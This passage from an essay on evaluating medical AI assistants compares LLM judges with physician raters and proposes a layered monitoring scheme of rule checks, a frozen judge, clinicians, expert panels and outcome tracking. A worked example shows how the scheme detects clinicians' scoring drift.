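Other medical studies have found much better agreement. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model and physicians chose the same one of four categories for answers to patients' questions about surgery 93.1 per cent of the time. Williams and colleagues also discuss OpenAI's HealthBench, whose developers reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. HealthBench graders check whether a reply meets specific requirements, such as stating a dose, while the Rwandan clinicians gave general scores from 1 to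 5. The studies differ in too many ways to show what caused the better agreement, but they suggest that frozen models are more reliable on narrow questions with definite answers.

The main appeal of using a model is its low price. In the Rwandan study, the most expensive model cost about 12 cents per answer, and each clinician received about $9.17. The savings make frequent checks possible, but they don't make up for a model's failure on a criterion.

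### Whether anything resembles the Planck constant

Physicists tied the kilogram to the Planck constant, so nobody has to store a reference weight, and laboratories can reach the standard by independent methods. In AI evaluation, proof checking comes closest to removing the need for a stored reference, because anyone can rerun a Lean proof on their own computer, and it will still pass with the same software in 2050. But proof checking can only show that an answer is correct, and only where people have agreed on a formal statement. Whether an answer is helpful or safe depends on what happens to people and what they value, so no constant of nature can replace human judgment of those qualities.

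A frozen model is more like the old metal prototype. It is the standard because people decided it should be, and it keeps any errors it had when they stored it. It also needs copies and custodians.

Evaluators can still get something like the second benefit, because the five references tend to fail for different reasons. A panel's members may share a habit, outcomes may depend on how sick the patients were, and a test may leave out a requirement. These errors are unlikely to bias results in the same direction. But a model that learned from the panel isn't an independent check on the panel.

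### A combined scheme for a medical assistant

Suppose an assistant advises health workers on diagnosis, referral and treatment in about 10,000 consultations a month. A hospital group or regulator that doesn't own the assistant runs the checks because, as Goldfarb and colleagues argue, companies can't credibly grade their own products. The figures below are illustrative, and scores run from 1 to 5.

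| Who or what checks | What they check | How often | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with rules for doses and allergies | Every reply | Immediately; pharmacists review the rules every three months | A reply that breaks a rule reaches a health worker |
| Frozen judge | 1,000 random replies and a set of archived ones | Monthly | Its scores shift on new or archived replies |
| Working clinicians, two per reply | 100 of the same new replies and 20 archived ones, without seeing the judge's scores | Monthly | Their average gap from the judge moves by 0.3 points on any criterion |
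| Maintained panel of six doctors | 60 replies that the clinicians scored and 40 archived ones | Every six months | Their average is 0.3 points from the clinicians', or from the archived scores |
| Examiners | Each panel member, on 50 replies with planted faults | Yearly | A member catches fewer than 40 |
| Epidemiologists | Hospital admissions and deaths within 30 days | Every six months | A significant rise, whatever the scores |

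The judge scores only criteria on which it has agreed with the panel. Clinicians would score demographic bias without the judge. The archive holds replies with the panel's earlier verdicts and reasons, and the panel adds new examples every round so that the archive stays current as the assistant changes.

A trigger of 0.3 points is a compromise between false alarms and missed shifts. If the gaps between judge and clinicians have a standard deviation of one point and the original comparison covered 400 replies, monitoring five criteria would produce about one false alarm every two years. A real shift of half a point would trigger a review in its first month about 96 per cent of the time.

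If each doctor received the Rwandan fee for each reply, the working clinicians would cost about $26,000 a year and the panel's two rounds about $11,000. The judge's 12,000 new replies would cost about $1,400. Doctors would cost far more in most countries, and the panel's regular practice would probably cost more than all its scoring.

The archived replies help reviewers decide where to look first:

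| Who has changed on archived replies | Likely explanation | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge | Its software or instructions have changed | Restore the stored version |
| Only the working clinicians | Their standards have drifted, perhaps through AI use | Have the panel score their recent replies |
| Clinicians and panel together | Shared drift or new medical knowledge | Look for evidence or guidelines that justify the change |
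| Nobody, but patients do worse | Everyone misses the same fault, or the patients are sicker | Compare patients with similar symptoms |

Suppose that in the ninth month the clinicians' average for referral advice rises from 3.9 to 4.4 while the judge's stays at 3.9. The gap has moved by half a point, which triggers a review. The clinicians may have noticed an improvement that the judge can't detect. But they also score archived replies half a point higher than before, which suggests that their scoring has changed.

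The panel meets early and gives the archived replies much the same scores as before. No guideline on referrals has changed. The clinicians report that their hospital has begun using a similar assistant, so they may have got used to its advice. This doesn't show that the old standard was better, so the epidemiologists look at 5,000 patients whom the assistant advised to stay at home. The judge scores all the replies these patients received, at a cost of about $600. Within a week, 40 of the 1,000 patients whose replies scored 3 or less went to hospital (4 per cent), compared with 80 of the other 4,000 (2 per cent). The difference is too large to put down to chance.

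Sicker patients may be harder to advise, so the epidemiologists repeat the comparison among patients with similar symptoms. If the difference remains, the reviewers have good reason to keep the stricter standard. They then set aside the scores clinicians gave after the last month in which the archived replies received the expected scores, and correct any published results that relied on them. They also bring in clinicians from a hospital that doesn't use the assistant, who score the archived replies before any new ones.
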